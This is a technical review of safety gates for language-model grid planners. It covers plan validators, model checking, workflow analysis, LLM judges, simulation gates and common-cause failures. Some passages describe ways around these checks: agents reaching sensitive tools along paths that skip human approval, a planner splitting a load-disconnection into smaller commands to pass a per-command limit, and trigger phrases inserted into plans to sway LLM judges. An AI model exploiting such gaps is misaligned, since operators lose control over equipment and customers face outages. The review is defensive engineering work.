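The simplest checker is a plan validator. It takes the plan and the PDDL domain and problem files, and goes through the plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions do not hold in the current state, the plan is invalid. Otherwise the validator applies the action's effects and moves on. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds.

For the three-bus job, an engineer could give the action "open line 1-3" the precondition that bus 3 needs at most 70 MW from elsewhere. Plan A and the reversed plan then fail at their first step, when bus 3 still needs 90 MW. Plan B passes, because bus 3 needs only 60 MW by the time the line opens. Plan C passes too, unless the engineer also forbids disconnecting customers.

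Validators can also check rules about the whole sequence of actions. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under temporal constraints, compiles the constraints into the planning problem, so any plan that is valid for the compiled problem also satisfies them. If a language model writes an action in the wrong format, the benchmark's checker substitutes the permitted action with the most similar spelling. This is reasonable for scoring a benchmark but would be dangerous in a control room, where "open line 1-2" and "open line 1-3" differ by one character. A gate should reject any action it cannot parse exactly, because if it substituted the wrong one, it would be checking a different plan from the one the equipment receives.

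A more serious weakness is that the list of effects can be incomplete. De Giacomo and Vardi show how to write a planning domain in temporal logic, and their version includes the standard assumption that an action leaves unchanged everything it does not mention. This works well for boxes in a warehouse, but on a grid, opening one line changes the flow on many others. Suppose the domain file lists only one effect for "open line 1-3", which is that line 1-3 is open. The validator's logic is sound, but because its model of the action is wrong, it treats the other two lines as still carrying 30 MW each and approves Plan A.

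Designers also have to decide what happens after a plan is rejected. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* covers vehicles, insulin delivery, household devices and meetings. In its design, the language model submits its complete plan as structured data, and a validator with a simulator checks the plan before anything runs. If the plan is unsafe, the system allows a limited number of repairs and then escalates or falls back to a safe default. The limit makes sense because a planner with unlimited attempts could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes through a gap in the rules.

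### Model checking

A validator follows one sequence of states, while a model checker follows every sequence that could happen, including those that result from events outside the planner's control. The model checker takes as input the possible states, the permitted starting states, the possible transitions, and the facts that hold in each state. It either confirms that every run satisfies the formula or returns a counterexample, a specific run that violates it.

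For Plan B, the model could include the possibility that the generator at bus 3 fails to start, so that the start command produces either 30 MW or nothing. A validator that checks only the case where the generator starts would approve the plan, but a model checker would find the run in which the generator stays off, the software opens the line anyway, and the remaining lines carry 90 MW.

Engineers could repair the plan by making it wait until the measured output reaches 30 MW. No run then overloads a line, but in the run where the generator fails, line 1-3 never opens, so the plan violates the goal, F (line 1-3 open). The specification therefore has to require the limits to hold in every run, but the goal only in runs where the generator starts.

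Many tools search for counterexamples of up to k steps by writing the question as one large formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬φ(s₀, …, sₖ).

The first term requires s₀ to be a permitted starting state, the middle terms require every step to be a possible transition, and the last term requires the run to violate φ. If a solver finds values that make the formula true, those values are the counterexample. If there are none, no run of k steps violates φ. When a plan has a known maximum length, this can be enough to show that it never violates φ.

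Checking a whole plan is difficult because there are so many possible states. Twenty switches that can each be open or closed already allow more than a million arrangements, before the model includes any generators or loads. Good tools avoid listing the states one by one, but Dantas and colleagues found no study that had model-checked a language model's plan with hundreds of actions.

Someone also has to build the formal model, and in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave that job to language models. They used a simplified task from PlanBench, a benchmark of classical planning problems, in which the only question is whether a plan is valid. Each language model read the problem description and the plan in English, then wrote a state-transition model and a temporal formula for NuSMV, a widely used model checker. For comparison, the same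 language models judged the plans directly.

GPT-5 reached 95.9% accuracy when it wrote input for the model checker NuSMV and 99.6% when it judged the plans itself. The first figure excludes the 6.9% of cases in which NuSMV could not process GPT-5's input. If those count as failures, accuracy drops to about 89%. The error rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall, and they also exclude these cases.

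| Model and method | Unusable output | Invalid plans approved | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, model checker | 7% | 0.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, model checker | 35% | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 3% | 32% |

The formal method was worse for both models. The model checker was presumably sound, so nearly all the extra errors must come from the translation. Ramani and colleagues also found cases in which GPT-5's formal model passed although it did not fully reflect the original plan. They value the formal method because it offers guarantees, but a guarantee is of little use if the plan was mistranslated.

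A control room can avoid most of this problem. Its planner issues structured commands, which ordinary code can translate, and engineers can write the grid model once, as they do the permanent limits. The results of Ramani and colleagues are a reason not to have a language model build a new formal model for every plan, but they don't count against model checking itself.

Model checking can also help people correct a plan. *VeriPlan* (2025) applies it to everyday plans written by a language model. In a user study, people rated the system's performance, usefulness and reliability higher with the checks than without them. Only 12 people took part, and a higher rating does not show that the plans were better.

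### Checking the agent's workflow

Developers often build an agent as a graph of steps, which may be calls to a language model, calls to tools, branching points or requests for human approval. Static analysis examines this graph without running the agent. It can show that every plan must pass through a certain check, but it can't show that a particular plan is good.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically extracts the graph from four common agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. The tool checks for structural defects such as dead ends and exits the agent can never reach. It also turns each temporal rule into a small state machine and follows every path through the graph while tracking the machine's state. It prints the path to any violation it finds. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph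 with 5,000 steps.

The tool found that, of 18 test workflows, five (27%) had structural defects and ten (55%) had no human approval step. Xavier and colleagues wrote these workflows themselves and deliberately included defects, so the percentages show that the tool can find such defects but don't measure how common they are in practice. Some of the ten workflows without an approval step were for low-risk tasks that arguably don't need one. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to the evidence that static checks detect structural defects.

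The tool's standard test for human approval is also very weak, because it checks only whether the graph contains a human step somewhere. An agent that requests approval to send a report but opens lines without asking would pass. A stricter, optional test removes all the human steps from the graph and checks whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool, which would mean that at least one path avoids approval. A control room would need the stricter test and would also need to label human steps explicitly, because for LangGraph the tool recognises them by the word "human" in their names. The tool would miss a step called "operator review", and it might accept one called "human-readable summary".

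The rules need careful reading. One of the 15 example policies requires that a software deployment be followed by an approval. A grid needs the approval first, and the tool's rule language has no direct way to write "no switching until someone approves". Under the paper's definition, this type of rule is violated only if a second deployment happens before the approval. A single deployment that is never approved leaves the state machine waiting for approval, which doesn't count as a violation. The LTLf formula G (deploy → F approve) would fail at the end of such a run. The software may be stricter than the definition, since Xavier and colleagues report that it caught an email draft with no later review.

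The analysis ignores the conditions at branching points, so it also follows paths that the agent could never take. As a result, it misses no violation that the graph and the rules can express, but it can raise false alarms, and nobody has measured how many.

### Checking network configurations

Formal checking is more advanced in data networks, where engineers have had suitable tools for about a decade. Batfish, an open-source tool, reads the configuration files of a network's routers, switches and firewalls. It works out which routes the devices would use and where each would forward traffic. An engineer can then ask, for example, whether any packet from the guest network can reach the payroll servers. The answer covers all possible packets, and if one can reach the servers, Batfish returns an example packet and the path it takes.

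This works well because the configuration largely determines where packets go. However, Batfish relies on a model of the devices, which can be wrong if a router has a software bug or uses a command Batfish does not support. It also needs assumptions about the routes that neighbouring networks announce. It analyses where traffic can go but does not predict whether a link will be congested.

A change that touches several devices can fail in the same way as the reversed Plan B. The old and new configurations may both block the guests, while a half-finished change, with the new rules on one firewall and the old rules on another, lets them through. Checking only the final configuration would miss this, so the engineer has to run the analysis on every intermediate configuration, in the order the devices will change.

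Systems that use language models to configure networks rarely include this kind of check. Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025) compare nine earlier systems in *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* and credit only one with verifying configurations before deployment. Six of the nine use an emulated or simulated network. Testing on such a network is useful, but it covers only the traffic that the testers thought to send.

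Another approach is to limit what the AI-generated part of a planner can do. *From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) proposes a design for transport networks in which a language model writes rules for which requests to serve first and which paths to prefer. Trusted code constructs the paths and checks each one for validity, delay and capacity before it reserves anything. Ojaghi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no such rule can make the trusted code break these limits. A bad rule can still waste capacity or turn away important traffic. Their experiments used a numerical search instead of a live language model, so they do not show that a language model would write good rules.

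### Language models as checkers

All of these methods need someone who can write formal rules. A language model can read a plan and a rule in plain English, but the published results on using one as the checker seem to contradict each other.

The worst result comes from Nguyen's *VerAct*, in which having four language models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41% across 28,080 episodes. Nguyen attributes this mainly to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). When a symbolic checker replaced self-verification, the agents succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and violated no constraints. An older study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), likewise found that results on reasoning and planning puzzles got worse when a model criticised its own answers and better when a sound external checker did so.

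*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) reports much more positive results. Language models reviewed records of people carrying out household tasks, with up to 90% recall (the share of real errors they flagged) and up to 100% precision (the share of their flags that were right). These two figures come from different models. DeepSeek-R1 had 100% precision but caught only 68% of the errors, while GPT o4-mini caught 90% in its best pairing, with 80% precision. Gemini 2.5 had the best combination, with 89% recall and 99% precision. Recall matters more for a gate, because every missed error is approved, and even Gemini 2.5 missed about one error in nine.

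Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The household judges needed only common sense to look for redundant, contradictory and missing steps, such as switching off a microwave that was never on. The planning problems that GPT-5 judged with 99.6% accuracy require a judge to track exactly which facts are true after each action, but they involve no physics. Nguyen is concerned with limits such as maximum medication doses and financial thresholds, where a checker may have to keep a running total and compare it with the limit at the right moment. Checking line limits is most like this last task, because the checker must calculate the flows after every step and compare each one with a rating.

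GPT-5's score also shows that the 2024 result no longer holds for strong models on simple planning problems. Newer models are better still, and they can call a power-flow solver instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. But once the solver has computed the flows, one line of ordinary code can compare them with 70 MW, and using a language model for that step would only add a chance of error.

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise between a language model and a formal checker. A language model first judges whether a robot's plan follows a rule and explains its verdict. A small neural network then uses the plan and the explanation to predict whether a model checker would reach the same verdict. If it predicts a different one, the system reverses the language model's verdict. Yang and colleagues trained the network on 400 plans that a model checker had labelled. Its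 predictions were right at least 95% of the time for simulated driving and a similar wheeled robot, and at least 90% of the time for a walking robot and a drone, which were not in the training data.

Two of the paper's terms can mislead. It calls a plan "safe" when the language model and the model checker give the same verdict, even if that verdict is that the plan breaks the rule. Its "probabilistic guarantee" is an estimate of how likely a verdict is to be correct, and it assumes that new cases resemble those in a calibration set. The comparison used GPT-4.1-nano, a very small language model, so the advantage of up to 15% over other methods may not hold against stronger models.

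The learned verifier took 2.5 seconds per plan on average, while the model checker took less than 0.1 seconds. If a formal rule exists, the model checker is both faster and more reliable. For rules that nobody has formalised, the learned verifier can help decide which plans a person should examine first. It should not release actions on a grid, because up to one in ten of its verdicts is wrong.

Language models may do better when they write the constraints and a solver does the checking. *FormalJudge* (2026), which works this way, outperformed language-model judges by an average of 16.6% in tests with seven agent models. Ramani and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5. The tasks and models differed, and a translation step can help more when the direct judge is weak.

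Unlike a formal checker, a language-model judge that reads the operator's original instruction might notice that the specification omits the customers and object to Plan C, though none of these studies tested that. The safest arrangement is probably to let such a judge block a plan or refer it to a person, but never approve one that failed a formal check. Hariharan and colleagues cite research in which short trigger phrases raised the scores that language-model judges gave, so anyone who can insert text into a plan may be able to influence the verdict. If the judge can only block or refer plans, an attacker who manipulates it can at worst remove an extra safeguard or cause a delay.

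### Long plans, changing plans and incomplete models

According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Many grid switching jobs are probably that short, so the number of possible states may be a bigger obstacle than plan length. A checker can handle longer plans by examining a few actions at a time. VerifyLLM, a 2025 system for household robots, worked best with a window of five actions. But a short window can miss violations of rules that link distant steps. For example, a plan might have a crew earth a line for safety in step 2, then reconnect the line in step 12 without removing the earth. A five-action window would miss the error because it can't include both steps.

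Static methods also need the plan or workflow in advance, whereas most deployed agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. An operator can require the planner to produce a complete plan before acting, and recheck the plan whenever it changes. This makes the planner somewhat less flexible, and there may not be time for it in a fast-moving emergency. The alternative is to check each action as the planner issues it, but such a check cannot account for actions the planner has not yet chosen.

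Even for a short, fixed plan, a valid proof guarantees safety only under the model's assumptions. In the model of the three-bus grid, customers at bus 3 use 90 MW throughout. If demand rises to 105 MW in the evening while line 1-3 is still out, the two remaining lines carry 75 MW each, and Plan B overloads them. A model checker would find this problem if engineers let demand vary between 80 and 105 MW in the model. But they would have to think of including that variation, and each added possibility increases the number of states to check.

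Temporal logic also cannot calculate power flows from the positions of the switches. It can compare 90 MW with 70 MW, but the 90 MW must already be in the model. For three buses, an engineer can work out the flows in every case by hand and add them to the model, but for a real grid they have to come from a power-flow calculation.

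## Simulating an action before it is released

A simulation gate calculates what a proposed action would do to the grid before any equipment receives the command. The same correctly formatted command can be safe or harmful depending on the state of the grid, so checking its wording can't establish whether it is safe. At night, when customers at bus 3 use 50 MW, opening line 1-3 leaves 50 MW on each of the other two lines, within their limit of 70 MW. When demand is 90 MW, the same command overloads both lines.

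### From switch positions to line flows

The gate follows the same steps for every action:

1. It reads the current state of the grid, including demand, generation and open lines.
2. It applies the action to a copy of the digital twin.
3. It solves the power flow for the changed copy.
4. It compares the result with the limits.
5. It releases the command if every limit holds. Otherwise it blocks the command, lists the violations and passes the case to a person.

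The third step often uses an approximation called DC power flow. Despite the name, engineers apply it to grids that run on alternating current. The voltage at every bus on such a grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the voltage angle θ of a bus measures how far its cycle runs ahead of the others. Power flows from buses that are ahead to buses that are behind. Wan, Silva-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *AC Assessment of DC Power Flow Screening for Data Center Hosting Capacity*, write the flow on a line from bus m to bus n as

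f = (θₘ − θₙ) / x,

where x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. To keep the numbers simple, let x = 1 for all three lines of the example grid, and measure angles so that a difference of 1 drives 1 MW. Bus 2 neither produces nor uses power, so whatever flows in must flow out. Bus 3 must receive 90 MW. This gives two equations:

θ₁ − θ₂ = θ₂ − θ₃

(θ₁ − θ₃) + (θ₂ − θ₃) = 90

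Only differences between angles matter, so θ₃ can be set to 0. The solution is then θ₁ = 60 and θ₂ = 30, which puts 60 MW on line 1-3 and 30 MW on each of the other two lines. For a real grid, software solves the same kind of equations for thousands of buses.

When Plan A opens line 1-3, the term θ₁ − θ₃ disappears from the second equation. The solution is then θ₂ = 90 and θ₁ = 180, so both remaining lines carry 90 MW and the gate blocks the command.

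The gate simulates Plan B's two steps in order. In the simulation, no line carries more than 60 MW after either step, so the gate releases the plan. Plan C produces the same flows, so the gate releases it too unless the gate also checks the clause about customers.

### TwinGridShield

Rafy published TwinGridShield, a gate of this kind, in August 2026. The language model has no credentials for the equipment and can request only four things: a change in a generator's output, the opening of a line, the disconnection of part of a load, or no action. (It can't ask to close a line, so a planner using this prototype could not restore one.)

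The release rule multiplies two tests, each of which gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] · 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S].

Here x is the current state, a is the action, and f̂(x, a) is the state that the twin predicts. S is the set of safe states. In a safe state, the grid is connected, the power flow has a solution, lines and generators stay within their limits, and the disconnected load stays within two limits, one for all customers and one for critical customers. The gate releases a command only if G = 1. If G = 0, the gate sends nothing to the grid, lists the violated limits, and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

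Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid out of S, under three assumptions:

- every request to the equipment passes through the gate;
- the equipment carries out only released commands;
- the twin exactly predicts every quantity that S uses.

Good access control can come close to satisfying the first two assumptions. The third, that the prediction is always right, is never exactly true of a real grid. The proof depends mostly on this third assumption, because if the prediction is always right and the gate releases only actions predicted to be safe, then every released action is safe.

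Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard teaching grid with five generators and 20 lines and transformers. It has no useful line ratings, so he made up his own, setting each at 135% of the line's normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was larger. Demand varied at random between trials. He used a random number generator in place of a language model and set it to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time in the 500 attacked trials. It did so 421 times.

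A check on the command's format released all 421, the same number as with no gate, and the filter for suspicious phrases released 210. TwinGridShield released none and blocked no safe actions. Across all the trials, it blocked 461 unsafe actions, of which 330 would have overloaded lines, 66 would have split the grid and 65 would have disconnected too much load. Nearly all of its checks took less than half a millisecond.

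Rafy's trials produced no unsafe releases and no false rejections, but only a programming error could have produced any other result. Rafy labelled an action unsafe if the DC model predicted a state outside S, and the gate blocks an action under the same condition, using the same model, measurements, ratings and limits. He acknowledges this and describes the result as evidence that the software implements its rule correctly. He also gives a 95% confidence interval of 0–0.76% for the rate of unsafe releases, but the interval does not estimate the risk on a real grid, because more trials of this kind would also produce zero.

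### When the twin is wrong

The more informative experiment gave the gate a slightly wrong model of the grid. The gate kept its original data, while Rafy judged each action against a grid with different loads or lower line ratings. He excluded trials in which the altered grid was unsafe before the action. The table gives the gate's unsafe-approval rate.

| Size of error | Load at each bus wrong by up to this much | All true ratings lower by this much |
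|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads did less harm than errors in the ratings, which all overstated capacity. The load errors were random, with some buses using more power than in the gate's simulation and others using less, so they partly cancelled out on the lines.

The three-bus grid shows how a wrong rating defeats the gate. If the true ratings are 20% lower than the database says, each line can carry 56 MW instead of 70. The gate still approves Plan B, which leaves 60 MW on two lines. (Rafy would have excluded this exact case, because line 1-3 already carries 60 MW at the start. If only the other two lines have the wrong rating, the grid starts out safe and Plan B makes it unsafe.)

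The gate still rejected no safe actions in these tests. The rating errors could not have caused such rejections, because any action that stays within the true, lower limits also stays within the higher limits in the gate's database. A gate with overstated ratings therefore looks excellent to its users, because they never see it block an action they think is safe.

The 30.09% figure is not an estimate for any real network, because it depends on the invented ratings and on how many of the proposed actions fall between the true limits and the believed ones. But a line's rating can vary over time. The Texas test grid that Wan and colleagues use has a separate rating for every hour, so a twin that stores one value per line will be wrong for part of the day.

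Rafy suggests safety margins, checks that measurements are recent, and stricter release thresholds, but tested none of them. A 20% margin would block Plan B. If the gate also reported that two lines were 4 MW over the reduced limit, the planner could start 34 MW of generation at bus 3 instead of 30, and the revised plan would pass. A margin is less useful when nobody knows how large the error is, or when the planner and the gate use the same corrupted measurements.

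A twin can also lack detail. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a language-model assistant connected to a twin of the Greek transmission network with 35 buses and 20 loads. The twin divides the measured total demand equally among the loads. If the three-bus grid had a second, tiny customer at bus 2, this method would assign 45 MW to each bus. After Plan A, the twin would show 45 MW on line 2-3, when the line actually carried almost 90 MW. This simplification may be good enough for answering general questions about the network, but not for releasing a command to a particular switch.

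### How other grid agents use simulation

Several grid agents use a solver but have no gate in Rafy's sense. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among software agents. A planner proposes a list of actions, an executor applies them to a copy of the network in a power-flow solver, and a validator checks that the violations are gone and no new ones have appeared. If the plan did not improve the grid, the system restores the earlier copy and tries again.

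Grid-Agent resolved every violation in every test when its planner was GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the two smallest models, its success rates were 63% and 44%. All the tests used small benchmark networks, the largest with 69 buses. A test counted as a success as long as no violation remained. Grid-Agent was allowed to disconnect customers, although the prompt ranked this remedy last, so a plan like Plan C would count as a success.

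Its rollback rule is also weaker than a release rule, because an improved state can still be unsafe, as when a plan reduces five overloads to two. The published pseudocode stops after a maximum number of attempts and returns the modified network even if violations remain. That is acceptable in an experiment on a copy of the network, but a gate for real equipment would have to block the plan when the attempts run out.

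Rojas and colleagues tested a contingency-repair agent that fully repaired 17 of 39 cases. They scored it by running the solver again on the final network after the agent finished and counting the violations, so it got no credit for merely reporting a repair. Total violations fell from 497 to 237. The same language model, GPT-4o, repaired 3 of the 39 cases when it had no solver and only one attempt. The agent's success rate fell from 62% on 14 buses to 23% on 57 buses, partly because it ran out of steps on the larger grids. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current ones would probably do better.

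*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) uses solvers for analysis and advice, and nothing in the system decides whether to release a command. One of its sample outputs shows why a gate should check the solution itself before comparing it with any limit. For a grid with 4,242 MW of demand, the system reported only 3,868 MW of generation, although generation has to cover demand plus losses. It also reported that the busiest line carried 3.97% of its limit. The software still rated the solution's convergence as good and found no violations, so a gate that looked only for exceeded limits would have approved the result. The language model's notes included the missing 374 MW and a recommendation to check the load data.

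Access to a solver also doesn't ensure that the planner sets up the right problem. Jin and colleagues had six language models look for the most dangerous single outages on a 118-bus grid, using the same tools. Five reported a worst overload of 137%, and GPT-5 Mini reported 165%. There was no reference answer, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 Mini was wrong or the other five missed the worst case. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, warn more generally that code can run without errors and still solve a different problem from the intended one. The gate should therefore set up its own simulation from the exact command it will release, rather than accept a simulation result from the planner.

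### A solver and an imitation of one

Some agent tests use a language model to simulate the equipment. The model reads the proposed action and describes what would happen. This makes it easier to look for risky behaviour, since nobody has to build a simulator for every tool. Grid-Agent's own paper describes a power-flow solver as its safety check, so Rafy's comparison of grid agents appears to be mistaken in listing the check as a sandbox of this type.

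Language models are poor substitutes for a power-flow solver. Rojas and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the data for standard test grids, with loads and generator settings changed at random, and asked them to calculate the power flow without tools. On the 14-bus grid, the average error per line was 2 to 5 MW. On the 118-bus grid, it was 54 to 99 MW, and GPT-5.5 did worst. When the same models called a solver, the average error was below 0.003 MW.

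On the three-bus grid, an error of 20 MW would be enough to make Plan A look acceptable. The imitated results also broke basic physics, since on 118 buses the power entering and leaving a bus differed by 61 to 95 MW on average. Newer models may be more accurate, and a model that can write and run code could build its own solver. But free, well-tested solvers already exist, so there is no reason to use anything else for this step of the gate.

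### What the DC approximation leaves out

A real solver can still give the wrong answer if its equations leave out something important. According to *Differentiable Power-Flow Optimization* (2026), the DC approximation ignores line resistance, reactive power and differences in voltage between buses, and its errors are typically around 20%.

Reactive power moves back and forth in each cycle without delivering any energy, but it takes up line capacity and strongly affects voltage. If a line carries P megawatts of active power and Q megavars of reactive power, its rating has to cover the apparent power, √(P² + Q²). After Plan B, each remaining line carries 60 MW. If it also carries 40 megavars, its apparent power is about 72 megavolt-amperes, which is above a rating of 70. A gate using DC power flow approves the plan anyway, because it checks only the 60 MW of active power against the rating.

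Wan and colleagues measured the effect on a synthetic Texas grid with 123 buses. For each bus, they calculated the largest data centre that the grid could supply, first with the DC approximation and then with the full alternating-current (AC) equations. The DC figure was too high at 113 buses. The median overestimate across all the buses was 43%, and at the worst bus the DC figure was more than ten times the AC figure. A one-gigawatt data centre passed the DC check at every bus but was too large at 37 of them under the AC equations.

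These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday switching, since the study loaded each bus to its limit, where the quantities the approximation leaves out matter most. But a single safety margin can't correct the approximation everywhere, because the typical DC figure was 116% of the AC figure around the Texas coast and 216% in the south.

Simplified power flow models are more dependable for line loading than for voltage. *Minimum Bounding Sets for N-1-1 Branch Contingencies Under Thermal and Voltage Limits* (2026) examines the loss of two lines in succession on a 118-bus grid. The pair of outages that looked worst in the DC model was usually also the worst in the AC model. Where the two models disagreed, using the DC model's pair could understate the worst loading by up to 21%. The best of the three simplified voltage models missed 6 of 53 violations.

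The usual reason for using the DC approximation is speed, which matters when searching thousands of options but much less when checking one action. In the Greek system, the backend calculations, some of which were AC power flows, averaged 0.16 seconds per request. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) combines the two methods. Its language model proposes additional lines to open when a utility has switched off part of its network to prevent wildfires. Software checks each proposal's grammar, then whether the lines are available and within the permitted number, then the DC power flow, and optionally the AC power flow.

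The AC step is worth making compulsory because, in half of the scenarios, it found no solution for the plan that GPT-4.1 mini proposed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on plans from a DC optimiser reduced that share to less than 10%, although a small conventional neural network did even better.

If no proposal passes, Chehade and Zhu's system does nothing, which is reasonable on a healthy grid but can be dangerous when lines are already overloaded. The simulation check also needs a rule for calculations that fail to find a solution. Otherwise, a program with no voltages or flows to compare with the limits might count zero violations and release the action. Mylonas and colleagues' system reports the result of a failed calculation as unavailable.

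### Disturbances and fast changes

Even the full AC equations describe only a steady state, and the usual software also typically assumes that one generator makes up any shortfall and that customers' demand stays the same when the voltage drops. In *Unifying Power Flow and Electromagnetic Transient Modeling*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary power flow calculations with electromagnetic simulation, which calculates the electrical waveforms in steps of about ten microseconds. Their test grid had 39 buses and got most of its power through inverters, the electronics that connect solar parks and batteries. After demand rose by 13%, the power flow calculation gave a voltage of 99.5% of the nominal value at one bus. The electromagnetic simulation settled at 92.3%, below the usual lower limit of 95%.

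Across a series of generator failures, the detailed simulation found eight line overloads and ordinary power flow found two. Gao and colleagues' headline figure of 75% fewer overloads comes from these counts, but a footnote adds that power flow found no solution for one of the failures, and that the detailed simulation found only four overloads in the cases power flow did solve. Power flow also reported far too many voltage problems, 68 compared with 24 in the detailed simulation. A gate built on power flow would have approved some unsafe actions and rejected some safe ones.

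The detailed simulation is far too slow to replace power flow in routine use. It took about six million times as long, so it would need around 100 minutes for a case that power flow solves in one millisecond. Gao and colleagues propose a faster method that computes the same final state directly. It found every violation that the detailed simulation did and took at most 2.7 times as long as power flow on small grids.

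Their method still calculates only the state in which the grid would settle, not whether the grid will reach it. Meng and colleagues, who work at the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, point out that power-flow results alone cannot show that a grid will remain stable after a disturbance. When Plan B opens line 1-3, the flow on the other lines jumps from 20 to 60 MW, and the generators at buses 1 and 3 swing against each other before they settle. If the swing is too large, they lose synchronism and protective equipment disconnects them, even though the calculated final state was acceptable. Checking for this requires a dynamic simulation of the grid in the seconds after the switch opens. None of the grid agents described here runs one before acting.

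The transition between the starting state and the final one also matters in other infrastructure. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes using digital twins to test an agent's decisions in data centres, covering computing, power, cooling and optical links. For example, moving computing work to another rack can overload a cooling circuit and force the machines there to slow down. The optimisation model that chooses the actions leaves out how long temperatures and coolant flows take to settle, so the twin has to simulate these delays.

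### Sequences of actions

Rafy's gate tests one action against one snapshot of the grid, which isn't enough when several actions interact. Suppose demand at bus 3 is 60 MW and two agents each request to open a line. Opening line 1-3 sends the 60 MW through bus 2, and opening line 1-2 sends it over line 1-3. Either action passes alone. But if the gate checks both against the same snapshot and releases both, bus 3 loses its connection to the generator at bus 1. The gate therefore has to handle requests one at a time and update its snapshot after each release.

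Checking every step of a plan against the starting state can also block a good plan. In Plan B, opening line 1-3 is unsafe at the start but becomes safe once the generator is running. The gate should therefore simulate each step from the state that the previous step is predicted to produce. Repeating the check with fresh measurements before each command would also catch a generator that failed to start, though the plan would already be under way.

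An action can also become unsafe hours after its release, as Plan B does if demand rises enough in the evening. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) lets a language model run 24-hour simulations of local distribution networks. The software solves a separate steady state for each time step and reports the worst voltage of the day. It was built for analysis, but a gate could use a demand forecast to run the same calculation over the whole maintenance period.

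A plan can exceed a limit on a total even if each of its commands passes the check. Suppose a gate allows a planner to disconnect at most 20 MW of customer demand. Plan C, which disconnects 30 MW, fails as a single command. If the planner splits it into two commands of 15 MW, and the gate measures each one against the demand at that moment, both pass. To enforce the limit, the gate has to record how much power customers were using before the plan began and measure each command against that figure.

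## When the planner and the check rely on the same wrong data

A gate that runs its own simulation can still start from the same wrong measurements as the planner. Suppose customers at bus 3 use 90 MW, but the meters report 60 MW. The planner calculates that opening line 1-3 will leave 60 MW on each of the other two lines, within their limit of 70 MW, and proposes Plan A. The gate repeats the calculation with a better solver, also gets 60 MW, and releases the command. The two lines then carry 90 MW each, which is 20 MW over their limit.

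The agreement between planner and gate shows only that both did the arithmetic correctly. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure, in which the gate approves an unsafe request because the measurements or records behind its approval are corrupt. A second gate would not help if it read the same meters.

### Why separate checks fail together

Safety engineers use the term "common cause" for a single fault that defeats several protections. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous action in 1 job out of 100, and a gate misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If these errors are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through in 1 job out of 10,000. But if bad data misleads both in 1 job out of 200, dangerous actions get through about fifty times as often, and better software in the planner or the gate barely lowers that rate.

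Independence is hard to achieve even when people work separately. One proposal for making critical software more reliable was to have several teams write the same program, then run all the versions and take the majority answer. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption with 27 versions of a missile-defence program, written by students at two universities who were told not to discuss the work.

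Each version had to pass 200 trial cases and then ran on a million more. Even the worst version succeeded on 99% of the inputs, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of them. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Some of the shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the subject. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

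AI coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems and obtained 48 working versions in three programming languages. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

Majority voting among three versions still removed the mistakes that only one version made, which cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average and at most 419 times, apparently because many versions used the same wrong formula for the smallest circle around three points.

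Testing can't establish that the planner and the check fail independently in the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme levels of reliability such systems need.

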